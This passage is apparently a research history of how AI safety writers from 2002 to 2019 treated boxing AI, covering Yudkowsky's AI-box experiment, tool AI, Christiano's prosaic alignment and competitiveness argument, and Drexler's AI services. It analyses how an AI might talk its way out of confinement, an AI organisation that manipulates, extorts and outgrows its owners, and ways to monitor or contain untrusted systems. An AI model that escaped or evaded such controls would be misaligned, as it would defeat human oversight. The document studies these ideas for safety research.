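# Prosaic alignment and the expectation of widely deployed AI, 2016–2019

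## What isolating an AI meant, and what writers expected before 2016

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of its early literature concerned machines far more capable than people. One of its oldest proposals is isolation, or boxing, which means running an AI with little or no contact with the outside world, for instance with no internet connection and only a narrow text channel to its operators. By the early 2020s developers were instead giving language models (programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of text) the ability to act through other software, such as a search engine, a web browser or a command line, which is called tool use. Some observers asked why safety researchers had not pressed for isolation. A possible answer is that the researchers had dropped the idea between 2016 and 2019, when the alignment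 researcher Paul Christiano, the engineer Eric Drexler and others described powerful AI as something people would build by ordinary machine-learning methods and use throughout the economy.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom classed isolation as a form of capability control, which EA Forum's *Capability control method* defines as preventing bad outcomes by restricting what an AI can do. The alternative is to shape what the AI wants. Christiano calls his version of that aim alignment, which means making an AI that tries to do what its operator wants. His term "prosaic AGI" refers to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at the human level or above, that people build without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is research on aligning AI of that kind.

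Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described a fast takeoff, an "intelligence explosion" in which human-level AI leads "fairly rapidly" to systems that far surpass humanity as a whole. The speed of takeoff affects who would have to isolate dangerous AI. If takeoff is fast, the dangerous machine may be a single system in one laboratory, where one team decides whether to isolate it. If takeoff lasts for years, many companies will probably be using strong AI daily before the most dangerous systems exist, and the entire industry would have to practice isolation routinely.

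### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), argued against a common proposal to keep a new AI in sealed hardware, with one channel to its programmers, until they were convinced that it was safe. "Humans are not secure", he wrote, and he claimed that a mind that thinks faster and better than a person could persuade its keeper to release it using text alone. His opponents answered that they could always say no, so he offered to play the part of the AI against them.

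The game takes place in a private chat channel and lasts at least two hours. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including flatly refusing and dropping out of character, as long as he keeps talking. The person playing the AI may use any argument, honest or dishonest, but may not offer real money or favours. Tricks do not count, because the gatekeeper must knowingly decide to let the AI out. Yudkowsky wrote down most of these rules only after the first two runs. The players in those runs had agreed only on secrecy and the minimum time, though he says he followed the rules that applied to him in both.

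Yudkowsky (2002) announced the two runs on a mailing list in *AI-Box Experiments*. Nathan Russell had played the gatekeeper in March of that year and David McFadzean in July. Yudkowsky had promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if he failed to persuade them, but both let him out. Yudkowsky estimated on the list that McFadzean had held out for about four hours.

How he did it remains secret. Under the rules, the players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to share more, and Yudkowsky refused when a member of the list asked to see the conversations. He expected readers of a transcript to decide that the same words would not have worked on them.

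The result is hard to use because two people gave in, with almost nothing at stake, to a method that nobody else can examine. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A reader, Hal Finney, suggested that gatekeepers should first answer questions in public, so that outsiders could judge how firm their resolve had been. At most, the runs show that a person can talk some people out of such a commitment, which slightly supports the claim that a much cleverer machine could do so too. They don't show how often this would happen.

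Yudkowsky said he would play only against people who advocated an AI box and could not imagine any AI persuading them. Isolation therefore had defenders in the early 2000s, though the page does not show how many.

### Leakproof worlds and oracles

The philosopher David Chalmers was friendlier to the idea. He spoke about a "leakproof singularity" at the October 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the prospect of AI that exceeds human intelligence (Wood 2009, *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*). He developed the idea in a 2010 paper.

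Chalmers distinguished internal constraints, which concern how an AI is made and what it values, from external constraints, which concern its relations with people. Even designers who believed their system was benign would want to verify this before giving it free access to the world. He therefore suggested creating the first such systems inside a simulated world, where they could act freely without directly affecting ours, while researchers studied their behaviour in many different environments. Ideally no information would leave the simulation, but he conceded that a perfect seal was impossible, or at least pointless, because people have to observe the system to learn anything from it, and observing it lets information out.

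Chalmers's box was a stage in testing, and people would let the system out once they trusted it. He did not forecast that developers would take this precaution. He wrote that commercial, intellectual or military competition might well lead them to ignore constraints of every kind. He recalled asking cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point whether the American government might try to prevent the creation of such AI. They thought it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to create it first. Chalmers largely put this problem aside and asked which constraints would be beneficial in principle.

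An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. *Oracle AI*, an entry in LessWrong's community encyclopedia, credits the name to Bostrom. An oracle would stay restricted for as long as it existed, since people would get all their benefit from its answers. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed and criticised various methods of controlling an oracle. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain dangerous.

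### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the oracle debate had overlooked a simpler possibility, an AI that is a tool rather than an agent. In May 2012, his *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend Yudkowsky's institute to donors. One of his objections was that its staff neglected this distinction.

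Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best, leaving the user to do what he likes with the result. In his description, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences of A and the other actions that would score well. He said that in most modern software, programmers can separate these two steps and choose which version of the second to write.

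The oracles Karnofsky had read about were hostile agents "trapped in a box". He thought a tool needed no such guarding because it had no wants and so no motive to deceive anyone. He also thought the tool should be the default picture of how general AI would work, since practically all existing software could run that way. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He replied that developers that reckless would not use the institute's safety theory either, and that the world would need security measures against them.

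In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky (2012) answered that displaying a plan is much harder than it sounds. The full reason for a chess computer's move is a tree of billions of possible continuations, which no human can read, so a tool has to select what to tell its user. If programmers have it select for accurate predictions, the outcome may be terrible. In an example Yudkowsky took from a reader's comment, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program reports that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If programmers instead have the tool select for good outcomes, it may tell people convenient falsehoods.

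Yudkowsky also disputed the forecast, arguing that most software acts without asking anyone. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix and a trading program places orders within microseconds, because human advice would cost more than it was worth. He added that AI programmers were generally more eager to build self-driving cars than "just" to do Google Maps. This seems the stronger half of his reply, because anyone could check it against the software of the day. It is also an economic argument, and Christiano's 2016 essay on prosaic alignment used a related one.

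Tool AI, which leaves every action to a person, is easily confused with tool use, in which a language model acts for itself through other programs. Tool AI also differs from isolation. Karnofsky allowed that his system might gather data through a fixed set of safe actions, such as queries to a Google service, and that people might give it more freedom to gather data as they gained experience. Somebody who gave up on tool AI after reading Yudkowsky could still have believed in isolating an AI.

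### Bostrom on capability control

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought most of these ideas into one scheme. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a summary for an online reading group's discussion that December, Bostrom listed boxing with other forms of capability control. Developers could also give an AI incentives to cooperate, stunt it by limiting its abilities or information, or set tripwires, which are tests that trigger a shutdown if the AI crosses some boundary. On boxing, he observed that an AI has to interact with the world to be useful, and that small interactions are hard to eliminate.

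Bostrom argued that developers would need some form of control in place before an AI became superintelligent. A post from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies explains his reasoning that a superintelligent AI might have a decisive strategic advantage over humans, who might then be unable to restrain it at all. But he thought capability control was temporary and auxiliary at best, and that in the long run people would have to get the system's motives right.

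*Superintelligence 13* also objects, in a note separate from the summary of Bostrom, that boxing only stalls a superintelligence, because its owners cannot use it to its full capacity and somebody less careful will sooner or later overtake them with an unconstrained one. The note compares boxing to slowing down AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for something better. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a controlled AI might be almost as useful as a free one that shared its owners' goals, or might at least help them reach a more stable situation.

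A political scientist in the discussion objected that other participants often wrote "we" and "us" as though all developers would be similarly careful, when rival states, and even rival agencies within one state, would not be. *Superintelligence 13* proposes, among other topics, further research on how much pressure there would be to build AI without controls. So at the end of 2014, people who studied isolation closely did not assume that developers would adopt it. The same notes mention two schemes by Christiano, one for getting useful work from an unfriendly AI and another for a box that relied on cryptography.

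### Three assumptions and how to test them

The record before 2016 is mixed, so we can't simply assume that the field once held to isolation and later "gave up" on it. An isolation assumption may be a prediction that developers will isolate powerful AI, a recommendation that they should, or a reliance on isolation, where a safety plan works only if they do. A researcher can make the recommendation without the prediction, expecting every laboratory to connect its systems to the internet but urging them not to.

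The prediction has the least support in the older literature. Chalmers suspected that competition would work against constraints, Yudkowsky pointed out how readily programmers leave people out of the loop, and Karnofsky's forecast was about tools. If researchers in 2016–2019 did not expect isolation, their forecasts and scenarios should depict wide deployment, meaning that many people and organisations use AI for real tasks with effects outside the laboratory. Survey answers could also provide evidence, but all of this evidence has to concern powerful AI. A 2017 remark that translation software was everywhere would not count, because nobody had proposed isolating translation software.

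Chalmers recommended isolation for early testing, and Bostrom saw it as a possible stopgap. The best evidence that researchers had withdrawn such advice would be statements that isolation's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Safety guidance that omitted isolation where one would expect to find it would also be some evidence. Silence alone is weak evidence, because people stop discussing a precaution when they think it is useless, when they think it is obvious, or when existing systems are too weak to need it. Laboratories' actions are also uncertain evidence, because a company may release a model against the advice of the people who study its risks.

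Reliance is the easiest of the three to check, because a technical proposal contains the evidence needed. If the proposal's argument for safety still holds when the AI is in full contact with the world, the proposal does not rely on isolation, even if its author would welcome a box as extra protection. Yudkowsky argued against reliance in 2002, and Bostrom would accept it only for a time. Some researchers continued to write about containment and oracles after 2015, and any overall assessment has to include their work.

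All three assumptions can concern isolation in training, while people build and test a system, or isolation in use, while it does its work. Chalmers meant isolation in training, but the debate about oracles was mainly about isolation in use. Wide deployment conflicts with isolation in use almost by definition, but not with isolation in training, since a company could test a model on a sealed machine for a year and then sell it to everyone. Only plans to train or test powerful systems in contact with the outside world would show that researchers had abandoned isolation in training. Isolation in current experiments also does not show how developers would handle a dangerous system. A program that learns a video game inside a simulator has no contact with the world only because the experiment requires none.

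The mainstream of the field can reasonably mean the researchers, agendas and organisations that had most of AI safety's staff, money and citations in 2016–2019, so far as anyone can measure these. An essay by Christiano is good evidence of what he thought, but it is evidence about the mainstream only if there is some sign that other researchers agreed with him or built their own work on the same premises.

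## Christiano's 2016 argument that restricted AI would be outcompeted

Paul Christiano published "Prosaic AI alignment" on his blog on 19 November 2016, while a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. He finished his doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then worked on alignment at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, according to the interviewer Daniel Filan (2021). In 2018 he republished the essay in *Iterated Amplification*, a series of posts about his approach to alignment.

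In the essay, Christiano argued that alignment researchers should work on prosaic AGI, which developers might build by running known learning algorithms with far more computing power and adjusting the details until the algorithms worked.

Christiano disagreed with people who thought alignment research should wait until AGI was closer, when researchers would know what they were dealing with. He argued that if AGI needs no new ideas, researchers could already see roughly what it would look like. By building it, they would learn which method worked and get experimental data. He thought this might make alignment research several times more efficient, but would not be enough to lead researchers who had no idea how to proceed to a solution.

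He also put a limit on how much their ignorance could slow researchers down. Suppose the right safety method depends on which of several designs developers use, and researchers work on the likeliest one. If that design has probability p, knowing the design in advance would speed up their work by a factor of at most 1/p, which is two for a design with an even chance. The details most likely to matter were large architectural choices, and he thought there were relatively few of those.

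### Why a 10% chance was enough

Christiano put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He needed only a chance large enough to justify the research. He thought any other kind of AGI would probably share many techniques with the prosaic kind, so the work would carry over. He also guessed that an hour of alignment research was worth perhaps ten times more if AI arrived within 15 years than if it arrived later, because by then many more people would have worked on the problem. He thought AGI was more likely to be prosaic if it arrived early.

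He had been more doubtful in *A possible stance for AI control research*, an essay from his blog that was copied to Arbital and that "Prosaic AI alignment" links to. He wrote there that the control problem was unlikely to matter soon, or to involve only the techniques that then looked most promising. He still favoured working on those techniques, because assumptions about more distant systems looked at least as shaky and researchers could run experiments on existing systems. Critics had told him that the same reasoning, applied decades earlier, would have led people to study the safety of expert systems, an older kind of AI program. He thought that would have been a reasonable use of their time, because even a 10% chance that the old methods would scale far past human level would have been "a huge consideration".

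Christiano guessed in another Arbital post, *Scalable AI control*, that doing nothing about AI control would turn out to be enough. He studied unfavourable paths because this helped him find useful research problems, much as a car engineer keeps inventing safety features even though next year's model will probably include all reasonable precautions. His essays from this period are therefore better evidence of the dangers he wanted to prepare for than of the future he expected.

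### The organisation that outgrows its owners

Christiano's essay introduces wide deployment through the example of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher score, or reward. He thought developers would most likely train superhuman prosaic AGI this way. It was easy to imagine such a program playing games far better than any person, but nobody had a ready-to-implement method for training one to pursue human values.

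Christiano asked readers to imagine using reinforcement learning, with profit as the reward, to run a decentralised autonomous organisation, which operates through software instead of human managers. A powerful enough system could outcompete human organisations. It might make and sell cheaper widgets, but it might also influence government policy, or manipulate and extort people.

At first, the shareholders might capture the value that the organisation creates, as long as they keep effective control of its computers and its reward signal. While such organisations are weak enough for existing laws to govern, they would probably benefit humanity even if they reinvested all their profits. Problems arise when they grow much more powerful than their owners and the police. Christiano knew of no ready way to make a prosaic AGI actually represent its shareholders' interests, and he was pessimistic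 about human prospects in a world of such organisations.

This AI trades, lobbies and handles money, so it is far from a sealed machine. Christiano used the example to show what goes wrong when a system pursues an easily measured reward, and a commercial setting suited that purpose. He did not argue that developers would allow an AI to do these things. The example shows that he found wide deployment easy to imagine, but it is only weak evidence of how likely he thought it was.

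### Handicapped systems and defectors

In a section called "Behaving cautiously", Christiano considered how people might respond to this danger. They could refuse to let powerful reinforcement learning systems act autonomously, or handicap them enough to keep effective control. An AI that can only exchange text with its operators is handicapped, and so is Karnofsky's tool, which leaves every action to a person. The argument that follows therefore applies to isolation in use and to many other restrictions, although Christiano did not mention boxes.

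If everyone agreed to deploy only handicapped AI systems, anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and Christiano noted that some people would even prefer a world dominated by machines. The reward for defecting increases with the power of the AI. He thought that with very powerful systems, a few defectors might quickly overtake "the honest majority".

In his reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky had already made an economic argument against software that waits for human advice. Christiano added competition between developers to the argument. A cautious company might accept the cost of human supervision if it had no rivals, but it has rivals that may be unwilling to accept that cost.

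Christiano compared AI in this situation to nuclear weapons and called both "destructive technology". He had introduced the comparison five days earlier in *Handling destructive technology* (2016), where he argued that solving AI control only delays the need for global coordination, although he thought the work was still valuable. He believed that humanity would eventually have to cope reliably with technologies that a few people could use to do enormous damage, and that it could not yet do so.

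Christiano still wrote of the restricted world, "I think we could probably handle this situation", though he saw a significant risk of trouble. The risk would be greater if AI progress were surprisingly rapid, alignment proved very hard, politics were tense or dysfunctional, or many separate groups were developing AI. Another danger was a "hardware overhang", in which enough computers already exist to run powerful AI on a large scale as soon as somebody writes the software.

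Christiano was "extremely unhappy" with such a risk because he thought there were few plausible ways for humanity to damage its future permanently, and this was one of them. Someone who gives a restricted world an 80% chance of surviving can consistently say that people would probably manage and that researchers should urgently look for something better. (The 80% is an illustration. Christiano gave no number.)

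### How much the restrictions cost

How quickly a defector gets ahead depends on what the restrictions cost. Consider an invented example with ten equally rich actors. Nine of them keep their AI restricted and grow by 20% a year. The tenth drops the restrictions and grows at a faster rate, g. If each starts with one unit of resources, then after t years the nine together have 9 × 1.2^t units and the defector has (1 + g)^t. The defector catches up with all nine combined when

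t = ln 9 / ln((1 + g) / 1.2)

This takes about 27 years if the defector grows by 30% a year, and about 4 years if it grows by 100%. The table also includes a case in which the restrictions barely slow growth, and a second set of results for a defector that starts with 1% of all resources (so that 99 replaces 9 in the formula).

| Defector's yearly growth, against 20% for the rest | Defector starts with a tenth of all resources | Defector starts with a hundredth |
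|---|---|---|
| 21% | about 265 years | about 554 years |
| 30% | about 27 years | about 57 years |
| 100% | about 4 years | about 9 years |

Cutting the defector's starting share to a tenth only about doubles the time it needs, because growth compounds. This supports Christiano's claim that a small number of defectors could be enough. But the growth rates matter far more, since the same agreement lasts for centuries in the first row and collapses within a decade in the last.

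Whether these times are long enough depends on how long alignment research would take. Christiano wrote that if prosaic AGI appeared tomorrow, people would be in this precarious position until they completed one of the existing research programmes or developed a new one. An agreement that held for 27 years might give researchers enough time, but one that failed after 4 years probably would not.

The example leaves out how other actors might respond to the defector. Some might copy it once they saw its profits, which would speed up the collapse. The majority, which starts with nine times the defector's resources, might instead refuse to trade with it or seize its computers. The example also assumes that restrictions lower the rate of growth. If they only made each actor 10% less productive and left its growth rate unchanged, a defector would gain a little and then pull no further ahead.

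Christiano did not estimate how much any particular restriction would handicap an AI, and isolation would surely handicap some systems more than others. A system that proves theorems could send its results through a text channel and lose very little. A system that trades shares or runs a company's logistics would be nearly useless without a connection to the world. The argument is strongest for the kind of AI in his example and much weaker for an oracle that does mathematics.

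### The competitiveness requirement

If people break safety agreements because safety is expensive, researchers can help by making it cheaper. This is the reasoning behind Christiano's requirement of competitiveness, which says that a safe system should cost only slightly more than an unsafe one and be nearly as capable. In *Scalable AI control* he described his aim as minimising the gap between how well AI systems can serve our values and how well they can pursue other values. He would have been pleased with a safety technique that made future systems only 1% harder to deploy.

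The same post gives an example of a method that fails the test. Engineers could train a self-driving car to copy a human driver. A person takes hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, so the car would learn the same delay, however good its learning algorithm was. A car that learned from goals, such as avoiding crashes and arriving quickly, could react sooner. As AI improved, the car that copied people would fall further behind.

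Christiano also considered what society could do if safe AI remained less efficient than unsafe AI. Arbital's *Technical and social approaches to AI safety* discusses options such as international agreements to restrict unsafe AI or confiscate resources under its control. A single cautious project might also stay so far ahead of its rivals that it could use safe but inefficient AI. Christiano was sceptical of most of these approaches, especially the draconian ones that a very large efficiency gap would require, but he expected some informal coordination among AI researchers once the benefits of coordinating became clear.

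In slides from January 2017, also titled *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) turned the requirement into a research procedure. Researchers start with a "benchmark AI", which is whatever system works, and try to build an aligned version from the same ingredients. The aligned version must be nearly as efficient as the benchmark and remain so as the ingredients improve. If researchers fail, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, and unaligned AI grows in influence. Society then faces a legal or political problem whose difficulty depends on how close the researchers came to succeeding.

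He was stricter in a later essay about what alignment research should aim for. Anyone can avoid unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, he joked, so the only question is how much they give up by doing so. He would count an alignment method as a success if its overhead was "sublinear", meaning that the share of resources spent on alignment shrinks towards zero as AI becomes more powerful. He had two main reasons for this standard. First, it is fairly easy to see that a method is uncompetitive but very hard to say by how much, so a looser standard invites wishful thinking. Second, nobody can safely adopt an uncompetitive method alone. A country that handicapped its AI industry would risk losing ground to a less prudent rival unless other countries did the same.

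Wei Dai, a frequent critic of both Christiano and MIRI, doubted that anyone could meet this standard. He expected aligned systems to be more complex than unaligned ones, and therefore more expensive to design, maintain and secure. Christiano replied that he hoped the extra work would be sublinear but had never expected it to be zero, and he accepted that society would be willing to pay something for safety. The standard was an ambitious target, and he thought that if researchers could not reach it, they would learn a lot from finding out exactly why.

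Other researchers seem to have shared parts of this reasoning. In a MIRI research agenda on advanced machine learning, Taylor et al. (2016) cited a 2015 piece by Christiano when they argued that alignment methods must still work on much more capable systems. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depended on the AI not knowing some fact that it could discover. This counts against at least the kind of isolation that keeps a system safe by keeping it ignorant.

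In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, as Christiano did, argued that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety. They treated this as a collective action problem, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off, and looked for ways to help companies cooperate. So people could accept Christiano's account of the incentives and still work on making agreements hold.

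The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did not adopt the full requirement. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he later chose a definition of success that does not require safe developers to keep up with extremely incautious ones. He also wanted to keep open the option of giving up some of AI's benefits for safety. By this standard, a restricted AI that loses to a reckless competitor might still be part of a solution, if someone deals with the competitor by other means.

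### MIRI's objection

Christiano's best-known opponents on prosaic alignment were at MIRI, where some researchers thought aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They believed that people would first have to understand intelligence much more deeply, and that humanity would be in deep trouble if AGI arrived before then.

MIRI's researchers worried that machine learning could produce a capable system without its makers understanding how it thinks. For example, someone might train a neural network to predict which mathematical statements are true and still not know how a reasoner should handle uncertainty about mathematics. The network would contain some answer to that question, but its makers couldn't state or check it. By contrast, programmers can explain each move chosen by minimax, a classic game-playing algorithm that assumes the opponent will always make the best reply. The researchers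 wanted a similar understanding of general intelligence, because without it nobody would have a good reason to believe that a system was aligned.

Christiano replied that claims of impossibility are very hard to establish. To show that nobody can align prosaic AGI, a critic has to rule out every method anyone might think of, much as a security expert would have to rule out every attack before calling a computer system unbreakable. He thought no existing argument came close to that level of rigour. He still held this view in 2019, when he told Bergal (2019), in an interview for a project on optimism about AI, that there was no good evidence for confident pessimism.

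The reply is a good reason to do the research, but it does not show that the research will succeed. The lack of a proof that something is impossible is only weak evidence that it is possible, particularly when nobody has a working method. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* makes this point about the approach he later developed. It argues that his answer to one objection tended to make another difficulty worse, and that no single concrete version of the scheme seemed to overcome them all.

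Christiano's second answer matters more for isolation. If prosaic AGI is impossible to align, he wrote, people urgently need to know, because they could not catch up on alignment after building it and would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. Restriction therefore remained his fallback. He thought that if alignment research produced strong evidence of impossibility, it might persuade AI researchers to develop AI differently, or at least to begin serious talks about coordination.

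### Which isolation assumption the essay rejects

Christiano clearly rejected only one of the three isolation assumptions, reliance, and only as a lasting basis for safety. He considered a plan that works only while everyone keeps their AI restricted too risky, and the competitiveness requirement was his alternative. The safety of an aligned system that performs nearly as well as an unrestricted one does not depend on rivals restricting theirs. But he did not require the system to be safe under all conditions. In his later essay on the aims of alignment research, he hoped that AI systems would never respond to a bad input by trying to hurt people, "at least as long as we remain in physical control of the computing hardware" and of the training process. Owners can keep such control over a machine connected to the internet.

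Christiano was less definite about the prediction. His scenario begins with everyone agreeing to restrict AI, so he did not think such an agreement was absurd. He said that people could probably handle the result, but he doubted that developers would reliably keep to the agreement when they could profit by breaking it.

Christiano did not withdraw the recommendation in the essay. A reader could accept every step of its argument and still advise laboratories to isolate powerful systems until researchers had something better. His 2018 definition of alignment excluded secure boxes, but it did so to separate two approaches to control, not to advise against boxes. The essay's argument also barely affects the case for isolating systems during training, since a defector gains its advantage by deploying AI, and sealed tests beforehand would only delay it.

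## Drexler's AI services: capability spread too widely to isolate

Eric Drexler, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, had a different reason from Christiano's for doubting that a box could keep the world safe. He expected strong AI to consist of many systems in many organisations, so most of it would lie outside any one enclosure. His book-length report *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) sets out this view. It came out in January 2019, but he had been sharing its text as a series of Google Docs since December 2016, a month after Christiano's essay on prosaic alignment.

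### How services add up to general intelligence

Drexler started from the fact that AI research and development consists of separate tasks, such as devising training algorithms, searching for good network designs, writing benchmarks and designing chips. None of these requires a system that can do everything. If advances in AI can speed up and gradually automate all human tasks, they can do the same for AI research, since the parts that machines do not yet do are human tasks. Each advance then makes the next one easier, and progress could become extremely fast. He pointed out that programs were already finding better network designs and learning rules.

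In Drexler's version of this acceleration, one system designs a component, another tests it, and the improved component is used in the next round of research. No system has to modify itself, whereas earlier writers usually pictured a single machine that rewrites itself.

Drexler defined a service as a system that delivers bounded results on some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. No single service is generally intelligent, but developing a new service is also a task, so some services can do that. When somebody wants a job done that no existing service covers, the development services build one that does it. The whole collection can then do anything that an artificial general intelligence could do. He called this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, and remarked that the "C" was effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI.

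Drexler's main example was a translation system, which turns one text into another and then stops. To translate very well, it might need deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of them. He argued that if developers optimised the system for both quality and efficiency, it would use its computation only for translating. Even with more knowledge of the world than any person, it would have no reason to make plans about it. If he is right, the translator is safe because of the task it was optimised for, and the same argument would apply if its owner put it on the internet for millions of people to use.

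Drexler expected people to want systems that plan and act, and he counted agents with limited tasks among the services. He thought a single self-modifying agent with open-ended goals was unnecessary, because it would offer little that the services did not already provide. He still expected somebody to build one unless others actively prevented it, since many people dreamed of doing so and the services would make it easier.

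### Why "competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed"

In the two-page section 33 of his report, Drexler began by extrapolating from the machine learning of his day. Many groups were using a mixture of tools to produce prototypes and products, and some of the products were themselves tools for developing AI. He expected superhuman capabilities to come from more of the same activity. The technology was also becoming more varied, with separate work on vision, speech, translation and network design. He took this variety as evidence against the idea that a world-class research process would one day sit inside a single general-purpose system. He found it hard to imagine a plausible scenario with more AI capability "in a box" than in the world outside.

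Drexler also noted that AI is software, so people can train and run any design as often as they like, on different data and for different purposes. Anyone who can build one very capable system can therefore build others of similar ability to run alongside it. He concluded that the classic confinement problem, with an AI in the box and humans outside, was "better regarded as an idealization than as a concrete problem situation".

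Drexler thought the wide spread of AI capability was both bad and good for safety. Unless something constrains them, some people will be able to build systems that are radically unsafe or serve abhorrent purposes. But people can also use AI systems to manage other AI systems, for instance by having one propose a plan and a rival look for faults in the plan.

Drexler's argument concerns the world's total capability, so it supports a narrower claim than the title, which seems to predict that nobody will isolate strong AI. A laboratory could still seal off one dangerous model, and Drexler granted that individual systems might be "highly problematic". But he argued that sealing it off would not protect anyone from similar systems elsewhere. This is a good argument against relying on isolation as a plan for the whole world. It is much less useful for judging what one laboratory will or should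 do with one frightening model.

Widespread capability might even make a single box more secure. In Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, the gatekeeper faced the AI alone. A gatekeeper in Drexler's world could ask other systems of comparable ability to check the boxed AI's claims. Those systems might conspire with it, but Drexler thought developers could prevent this. A fixed function, for example, cannot negotiate or adapt its behaviour to suit another system's purposes.

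The weakest part of the argument is the forecast about who will own the capability. In the next section of his report, Drexler allowed that it might become strongly centralised, because one group could pull far ahead if progress accelerates and depends on proprietary tools. He answered that the leader would still be running many systems on many separate tasks, so the services model would still apply. But the claim that most capability will be outside any enclosure might be wrong, because a company with a large enough lead could keep all its services on one closed network. Drexler also noted that policymakers might favour centralisation because it would make central control possible.

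### Restrictions on the parts

Drexler kept several methods that Bostrom would have called capability control, and applied them to components. A system cannot do a task that requires information it lacks, so developers can limit it by choosing its inputs in training and in use. They can also limit its computing power and how much information it retains between tasks. Drexler stressed that these limits still hold when components work together, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however it encodes its messages. Developers can therefore limit what information a group of systems has, even if they cannot interpret the inner workings of any of them.

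Developers could also monitor which services a system calls on. It would be normal for a system that organises food production to consult services for preparing and delivering food, but consulting one for making neurotoxins that could go into food might trigger a warning.

In their MIRI agenda, Taylor and colleagues had warned against safety methods that depend on an AI not knowing something it could discover. Drexler conceded that inference blurs the limits of what a system knows, but thought it did so only within bounds. He wrote that no system could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. That is an easy case, however, and a system that has read most of chemistry could probably reconstruct a single missing paper. Information limits therefore look useful for keeping a system ignorant of whole subjects, but much less useful for hiding particular facts.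 Drexler did not claim that any one of these measures would be necessary or sufficient, and he left the choice to later developers, who would have more experience.

Drexler also distinguished basic research from applications. A better training algorithm affects the world only when somebody builds a product with it, so fast, automated basic research need not have direct effects outside the laboratory. People could set the research goals, judge the results and watch for trouble without slowing the work down, because they would not have to take part in every step.

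This argument bears on Christiano's worry that restrictions make developers uncompetitive. If Drexler is right, a laboratory could keep its research systems away from the world and lose almost no speed. This is close to isolation in training, although Drexler did not use the word "isolation" and said only that research need not be linked directly to applications. He did not extend the argument to products, which usually affect people directly, and he expected many of them to need extensive human involvement during development.

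### Getting safe work from an untrusted system

In section 30, Drexler considered a nearly worst case, in which developers are about to create an opaque, self-improving system with unknown goals. He asked how they could use its abilities without trusting it. His answer assumes that they have kept copies of earlier, harmless versions.

1. Developers go back to an early version and repeat the development with different training data, tasks and limits on resources. This gives them a variety of capable systems.
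2. These systems compete to write a "learning kernel", a small program that can grow into a working system when it receives computing power and some further components. The kernel must be able to produce systems for a wide range of test tasks, such as translation, robot control, spacecraft design and theorem proving.
3. Among the kernels that pass, the most compact wins. In symbols that are not Drexler's, the systems try to minimise L + λR, where L is the length of the kernel in bits, R is the cost of expanding it, and λ is a weight small enough that length matters most.
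4. Developers train the winning kernel on whatever data a particular job requires.

Every fact stored in the kernel makes it longer, and the training data can supply the facts later. The winning kernel should therefore contain almost no geography, history or biology, and so nothing it could use to plan against people. Drexler observed that even the best Go program in the world need not "know" that it is playing a game. The systems that wrote the kernel might be dangerous if anyone used them directly, but they only write kernels.

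Pressure for compactness should remove bulky knowledge, but it seems less certain to remove a short piece of harmful code. An unwanted tendency that appears only after training might take just a hundred bits, which would add little to a kernel millions of bits long. Drexler relied on competition between diverse systems to remove whatever did not help with the tasks. He offered the scheme as an example of what developers could do, without recommending it.

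Although Drexler's report calls boxing AI unrealistic, it also contains a plan for getting useful work out of systems that nobody trusts to act in the outside world. Drexler rejected the idea of confining AI as a whole, but he did not object to confining particular systems.

### A forecast that was also advice

In section 4, Drexler said that he was both predicting AI services and recommending them. He thought that companies already developed AI as services and could continue to do so all the way to superintelligence. He also thought they should, because it was safer. He called it fortunate that his prediction and recommendation agreed, since developers adopt safety measures more readily when the measures do not slow them down.

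The claim that research capacity will be spread widely is a forecast about the industry, and a reader can accept or reject it separately from the limits on a component's information. Those limits are options for a careful developer and would be worth considering even if the forecast failed.

The report is also indirect evidence of what its readers believed. Drexler explained in the preface that he wrote largely in response to discussions within the AI safety community, and that some sections answered Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. People rarely write a section against an idea that nobody holds, so some people he was talking to in 2016–2018 probably still pictured powerful AI in a box. He did not say how many, and his word "idealization" suggests that some of them may have used the box only as a convenient simplification.

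It is hard to tell how widely the argument was known before 2019. Drexler described his documents as "widely-read". The alignment researcher Rohin Shah posted a summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), on the discussion site LessWrong. Wei Dai commented there that the drafts had circulated semi-privately and that Drexler apparently had not wanted their existence publicly known. One of the site's curators, habryka, promoted the summary and called the report one of the most interesting things written on alignment in the past year, though he disagreed with large parts of it.

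### Would one agent outperform the services?

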